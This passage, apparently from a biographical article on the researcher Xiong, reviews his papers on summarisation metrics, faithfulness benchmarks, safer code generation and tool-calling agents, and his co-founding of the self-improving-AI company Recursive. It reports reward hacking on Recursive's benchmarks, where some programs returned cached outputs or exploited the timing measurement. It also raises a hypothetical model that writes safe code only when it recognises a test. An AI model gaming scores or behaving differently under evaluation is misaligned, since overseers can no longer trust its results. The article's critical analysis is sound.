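Researchers usually judged summaries by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary and was also used in the Decathlon. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński et al., 2020) tested how well ROUGE and 13 other automatic measures agreed with human judgment. Xiong was the fourth of six authors. Three experts and five paid online workers rated 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles, with separate scores for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

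Agreement depended heavily on the measure and the quality being rated. ROUGE-L, a common version based on the longest shared sequence of words, correlated at only 0.07 with the experts' ranking of models on coherence and 0.15 on consistency. ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word phrases, reached 0.71 on consistency. Fabbri and colleagues suggested that most of the models stayed close to the article's wording, which made overlap a reasonable sign of accuracy. No measure exceeded 0.40 on coherence. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few models.

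The human-written reference summaries were also a problem. The experts rated their coherence at 3.26 out of 5, compared with 4.16 for copying the article's first three sentences. Many were bullet points joined together, sometimes with advertisements for other articles. A model could therefore get a lower ROUGE score for writing a better summary than the reference.

Cheap ratings from online workers could not replace the automatic scores either, because they had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. The experts agreed well only after a second round in which they reviewed their largest differences. Other researchers have since used the expert ratings to test consistency checkers. *TRUE* (2022), for example, counted a SummEval summary as consistent only if every expert had given it full marks.

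### Answers that stick to the documents

Many companies now give a language model a set of retrieved documents and ask it to answer from them. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built a benchmark for whether models do so. Xiong was the sixth of seven authors. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes FaithEval, it has 4,992 questions, each with a passage of text. They fall into three groups:

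- **Unanswerable** (about 2,400): the passage is on the right subject but lacks the answer, so the model should reply "unknown".
- **Inconsistent** (1,500): documents disagree, and the model should report the conflict.
- **Counterfactual** (about 1,000): the passage contradicts common knowledge, and the model should answer from the passage anyway.

The paper's subtitle gives an example of the last kind, a passage in which the moon is made of marshmallows. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark paper, reports that models found these questions especially difficult and often answered from common knowledge. The scoring rule rewards only the answer in the passage, but whether answering from common knowledge is a fault depends on the use. A lawyer asking about a contract needs the answer it gives, even if that answer is unusual, while someone asking a general question may be better off if the model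 points out that the document is wrong.

FaithEval is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on language models for legal work, includes its unanswerable and inconsistent questions because lawyers often work with incomplete or contradictory material. A model tested only on the unanswerable questions could do well by always replying "unknown", so *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes testing each question twice, once with a passage that contains the necessary evidence and once with a passage that does not. A faithful model should answer only when the evidence is present.

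*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) shows why it matters to test systems on both answerable and unanswerable questions. In one setup, a system using OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.2% of the answerable questions, with 88.4% correctness, but declined only 30.3% of the unanswerable ones. When GPT-4o also reordered the search results, the system declined 48.3% of the unanswerable questions, but correctness on the answerable ones fell to 77.6%.

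### ERASER and the reasons behind an answer

A model can also give a correct answer with a misleading explanation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), on which Xiong was the fifth of seven authors, collects seven datasets in which people had marked the parts of a text that support the right answer. The benchmark distinguishes plausible reasons, which match what people marked, from faithful ones, which the model relied on, and it tests faithfulness by deleting text.

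Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer after reading the text x, and let r be the words it presents as its reason. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive and gives the words "a complete delight" as its reason. If its confidence falls to 30% without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6, which suggests they mattered. If its confidence is 85% with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05, so they were nearly enough on their own. A good reason has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

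DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of finding the important words in film reviews: the model's attention weights, and LIME, which repeatedly changes the input and observes how the answer changes. Attention matched the human markings better (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), which measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when the chosen words are removed. An explanation can therefore look right to a person even if it misses more of what the model used.

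The test can mislead because deleting words can leave a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. DeYoung and colleagues described measuring faithfulness as an open problem. ERASER also covers only explanations made of words selected from the input. Current language models usually explain themselves in their own sentences, which nobody can test just by deleting part of the input.

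### INDICT and safer code

Salesforce also developed models that write code, including the CodeGen series. Code that works can still be unsafe. An earlier study had found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs it obtained from GitHub's Copilot. In *INDICT*, Le, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to make generated code both safer and more useful without training the models further. Xiong was the third of five authors.

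The system uses the same language model in several roles, with different instructions for each:

1. The "actor" writes a first version of the code.
2. A safety critic looks only for security problems. It can search the web or look up a piece of the code before commenting.
3. A helpfulness critic sees those comments and checks whether the code does what the user asked. It has the same tools.
4. The critics continue their exchange, the model summarises it, and the actor revises the code.
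5. The system runs the new code. The critics then discuss any errors or test results, and the actor revises it again.

In one example, a program inserts a user's text directly into an operating system command, which would let an attacker add commands. In response to the critics' comments, the actor fixes this and adds missing functions. The discussion before step 5 matters because dangerous code could delete files the first time it runs.

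Le and colleagues tested the method on Command R, a model from the company Cohere, and on Llama and Code Llama models from Meta, with 7 to 70 billion weights. A separate experiment on Command R, without the search tools, shows what each critic contributed:

| Critics | Safe outputs | Outputs judged more helpful than the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 73.6% | 61.4% |
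| Helpfulness only | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| Both | 81.8% | 68.9% |

The baseline is 50% by definition. Each critic did better than the other on its own quality, and combining them gave the best results on both. The tools added less. In another experiment, they raised Command R's safety score from 76.8% to 78.3%, though the largest Code Llama model in that test gained five points.

With GPT-4o mini, INDICT also did better than seven other methods of revising code. Its outputs were safe 90.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the model alone and 86.9% for the safest rival, a version of the Reflexion method with added safety instructions. Its lead was larger on helpfulness, at 81.4% against 70.9% for the best rival. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that goes beyond code, INDICT raised the share of harmless responses from 23.6% to 51.5% for Command R and from 68.4% to 82.4% for the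 smaller Llama 3 model.

These figures depend on imperfect automated evaluations. For ordinary coding tasks, a program checked for more than 180 known patterns of insecure code, so it could miss a new kind of flaw. GPT-3.5 rated helpfulness by comparing answers, which is weaker evidence than checking that the code works. The method also requires more computation, since each answer takes many calls to the model. Le and colleagues warned that someone could reverse the critics' instructions to make code more dangerous, and recommended restricting the tools and running code in an isolated environment.

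INDICT's attack tests use malicious user requests, and its other tests look for accidental flaws. Like the work on bias, summaries and explanations, INDICT deals with faults that researchers can define and count. None of these papers tests for a model that pursues goals of its own, for example by writing safe code only when it recognises a test. INDICT would offer limited protection against such a model, because its critics and actor are the same model.

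## Senior posts at Salesforce and the move to Recursive

### Titles and the leadership of Salesforce AI Research

Xiong rose through four senior titles at Salesforce, though his public profiles do not date them. According to The Org, he was director of AI research, working on conversational AI and speech recognition, and then senior director, leading teams in language processing and computer vision. As vice president of AI research and applied AI, he set up a process for turning research into products. He held that title when he gave a conference talk on this, *Bringing Research Models into Production*. His last title, listed on his Salesforce author page, was senior vice president.

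Silvio Savarese, not Xiong, headed Salesforce AI Research from April 2021 onwards. Savarese left a tenured post at Stanford that month to become Salesforce's executive vice president and chief scientist, according to Salesforce's *‘We’re Interested in Huge Leaps’* (2022). *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, a profile from Sea, an internet company where he is a director, gives the same date and describes him as leading the research organisation. It is unclear who led it between Socher's departure and Savarese's arrival, and none of Xiong's profiles says that Xiong did.

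Xiong's publication record suggests that he has supervised many projects. On 27 February 2026, dblp, a computer science bibliography, had 656 entries for him: 376 preprints, 259 conference papers and 21 journal articles. Many papers have one entry as a preprint and another as a published paper, so the number of separate papers is much lower. He was last or next to last author on 25 of the 35 conference papers listed for 2025, and first author on none.

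Xiong's frequent co-authors in these years included Savarese, Huan Wang, Shelby Heinecke, Juan Carlos Niebles, Shafiq Joty, Doyen Sahoo and Chien-Sheng Wu. Wu, first author of the prize-winning 2019 dialogue paper, now leads a team at Salesforce and names Xiong among his mentors.

### CodeGen

According to LabIndex's *Salesforce*, an unofficial directory page, the CodeGen models for writing programs date from 2022, and the largest has 16 billion weights. Erik Nijkamp was the first of the CodeGen paper's eight authors, and Xiong was the last.

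Nijkamp and colleagues trained CodeGen first on general text, then on code in several programming languages, and trained one version further on Python. Their main interest was in writing a program over several turns. The user describes one step, the model writes code for it, and the user describes the next. If sₜ is the instruction at turn t and cₜ the code written in reply, the model draws its code from

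p(cₜ | s₁, c₁, s₂, c₂, …, sₜ)

Suppose a user asks the model, in three turns, to store the prices 40, 80 and 150 in a list, remove those above 100, and print the average of the rest. At the third turn the model has all three instructions and its own code for the first two, so it can reuse the name it gave the list. A test runs the complete program and checks that it prints 60.

The researchers wrote 115 problems of this kind. The models did better when given the steps one at a time than when given the same steps together, so the gain came from presenting them separately, not from extra information. The user still had to divide the problem into sensible steps, which coding agents now largely do themselves. A mistake in an early turn also stays in the text the model works from later.

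On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, the largest Python version of CodeGen solved 29.3% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 28.8% for OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex model. The lead is too small to mean much, but Salesforce released CodeGen's weights and OpenAI had not released Codex's, so outside researchers could now study and adapt a model of similar strength. INDICT later addressed the safety of generated code.

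### xLAM and calling tools

An agent is a language model set up to act in steps, for instance by calling software tools and reading the results. In September 2024 Salesforce announced xLAM, a family of "large action models" for use as agents, alongside a separate model for sales tasks. The xLAM paper has 21 authors, with Jianguo Zhang first and Xiong last.

The model receives a user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the model might write `get_order_status(order_id="4417")`. Ordinary software, not the model, reads this line, looks up the order and adds the result to the text. The model then answers the customer or calls another tool. A wrong tool name or a missing order number makes the call fail, even if the rest of the reply is fluent.

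Training requires many examples of correct function calls, which are expensive to write by hand. APIGen, a related 2024 project Xiong also co-authored, used language models to generate the examples and then checked each one in three stages. The first stage checked the call's format, the second ran the call, and the third used a language model to judge whether the result matched the request. The third stage is needed because a call can run without errors and still answer the wrong question, but it is also the weakest, because the judging model can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the call.

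The xLAM models ranged from one with a billion weights to one combining eight networks of 22 billion each. One of them ranked first on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public comparison of how well models call tools, ahead of versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce releases AI ‘large action models’ to power autonomous agents* (2024) reports the company's claim that the models were cheaper and more accurate than much larger ones. The ranking supports that claim for tool calls, but gives less information about long tasks, in which an agent must choose a series of tools and recover when one returns something unexpected.

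### MCP-Universe

*MCP-Universe*, a benchmark from August 2025, tested language models on such tasks using real services. Ziyang Luo was the first of its ten authors and Xiong was the ninth. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A service that follows the standard runs an MCP server, which lists the actions a model can take.

Luo and colleagues wrote 231 tasks using 11 servers, in six areas: navigation, code repositories, financial analysis, 3D design, web browsing and web search. Programs rather than a language model scored the results. Some checked the format of an answer, and others compared it with a fixed correct answer. For answers that change, such as a share price, the scoring program looked up the value at the time of the test.

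GPT-5 completed 43.7% of the tasks, Grok-4 33.3% and Claude 4.0 Sonnet 29.4%. One major difficulty was that each tool result added to the model's input, which soon became very long on long tasks. Another was that the models often failed to give unfamiliar tools their inputs in the right form. Connecting servers a task did not need also lowered performance.

Those scores describe agents as of August 2025. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the scores don't show what agents can do now. Comparing them with later results also needs care, because the services and their data change, which can make a task easier or harder for the same model.

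### Leaving Salesforce

Xiong probably left Salesforce in early 2026. LabIndex gives that date, and other evidence fits it. He co-founded Recursive, which began in about January, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), published on 14 May. Dblp lists six preprints by him from January 2026, several with Salesforce colleagues, but he could have finished that work before leaving. Salesforce's *A Global Voice in AI*, a leadership page updated in 2026, does not list him, though it names only four people.

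Some of his last Salesforce papers were close to Recursive's subject. *ReGenesis* (2025) is about language models that improve their own reasoning, and *MAS-ZERO* (2025) is about automatically designing multi-agent systems. He was a middle author on both.

### Recursive's plan and money

Recursive came out of stealth on 13 May 2026, having raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, and the investment firm Greycroft led the funding, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. Socher is chief executive. His seven co-founders are Xiong, Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Yuandong Tian, Tim Shi and Jeff Clune. The Next Web reported that the company had fewer than 30 employees and no product at the time. None of the company's announcements describes what Xiong does there.

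The company plans to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by the investor GV, describes a system that finds its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code. The first goal is a system with the abilities of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI research before moving to areas such as medicine and batteries.

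Recursive compares the process to evolution. An open-ended algorithm, as the founders use the term, keeps an archive of varied discoveries and builds new ones from them, instead of refining only the best result so far. This can help when an idea is useless at first but becomes valuable in combination with another.

### Results on three benchmarks

Recursive published its first results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (11 June 2026). Recursive's system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and checks the result, then uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones.

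| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs that run on graphics chips | 0.699 | 0.754 |

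Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

BPB = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the length of the text in bytes, and p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower score is better. A program using the previous best model to compress a million bytes would need about 937,200 bits, compared with 910,900 using Recursive's. On SOL-ExecBench, 1.0 is an estimate of the fastest the hardware allows, so the system closed 18% of the gap to that limit (0.055 of 0.301).

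The NanoChat comparison is the most informative. The previous best came from a public project by dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive removed minor cheats from that solution and averaged its score over ten runs. The researchers also started their system from a plain, much weaker model, and it improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's result. They acknowledged that the system may not have discovered the techniques independently, since its language models may already have learned many of them.

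In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), Socher said that Recursive's system can outperform "years of human optimization". The system beat a speedrun record that people had spent two years lowering by 2.2 seconds, or 2.8%. That margin does not show that it could have replaced those two years of work.

Unlike most research, all three tasks also have a clear score and allow quick experiments. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 leading models on another version of the NanoGPT task, some lasting eight days. The company said it was not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work at scale or that developers would use them in real training.

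The June results also do not show recursion. The system improved small language models and chip programs, but none of the three scores measures whether those improvements made the system itself a better researcher. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a conference talk with the same title as the article, Socher (2026) himself distinguished truly self-improving systems from short NanoChat optimisation runs.

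On 28 July Recursive announced a $410 million agreement with Amazon Web Services to run its research system on Amazon's computers. The amount equals 63% of the funding announced in May, though it covers several years. The two companies also plan to jointly develop infrastructure for automated research.

### Safety claims and objections

Recursive promises on its homepage to "prioritize safety" throughout and to reduce risks while maximising benefits. The page does not describe the tests it will use, what result would make it stop, or who outside the company could check. The World Economic Forum also describes the goal as safe self-improvement without explaining how Recursive will achieve it. GV points to the founders' earlier work on "rainbow teaming", which uses AI to generate varied attacks on a model so that developers can find its weaknesses. This experience is relevant, but GV is an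 investor and offers no evidence about the new system's safety.

BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a summary of the June article, reports cheating attempts on all three benchmarks. Some chip programs stored earlier outputs and returned them instead of doing the calculation, and others exploited the way the test measured time. Recursive responded with stricter automatic checks, developed with help from AI and people. These checks worked on tasks where a person can say exactly what counts as cheating. But a system that redesigns its own training could find ways to raise its score that nobody has thought to check for, and an AI checker might miss them for the same reasons.

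Critics disagree about whether danger or exaggeration is the greater problem. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a physics professor who objects to removing people from the process and called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Recursive has not said which decisions people will still make as its research loops become more independent.

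Others doubt that such systems are close. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, on shortages of data and computing power, which faster coding does not remove. It also notes the gap between writing code under human direction and managing a whole research programme. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to; a company speeding up its research is different from a system rebuilding itself.

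Some evidence suggests that research has sped up. Salvaggio describes an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic withheld the evidence that METR had found most useful.

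How much faster research becomes depends largely on whether the gains shrink with each round of improvement. If the first round makes research 10% faster and each later round adds another 10%, research is 2.6 times as fast after ten rounds. If each later round instead adds half as much as the one before, research is only 1.2 times as fast after ten rounds and has almost stopped speeding up. Recursive has not published results from successive rounds that would show which pattern its system follows. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a chance of about 60% that an AI will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Next Web reported.

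Clune, one of Recursive's founders, addresses the danger at length in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes of "tremendous risks" and of losing sleep over them, and describes himself as a longtime advocate of AI safety. Nothing shows whether Xiong shares these views.

Xiong has no known talk, interview or post giving his own opinion on AI risk or regulation. His Salesforce talk was about putting models into products, and his posts on the company's site present research. He co-authored *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), with 64 others, and *BingoGuard* (2025), on filtering harmful content, but neither paper can be read as a personal statement. Co-founding Recursive suggests that he thinks self-improving AI is worth building, but it does not show how dangerous he thinks it is or what limits he would accept.
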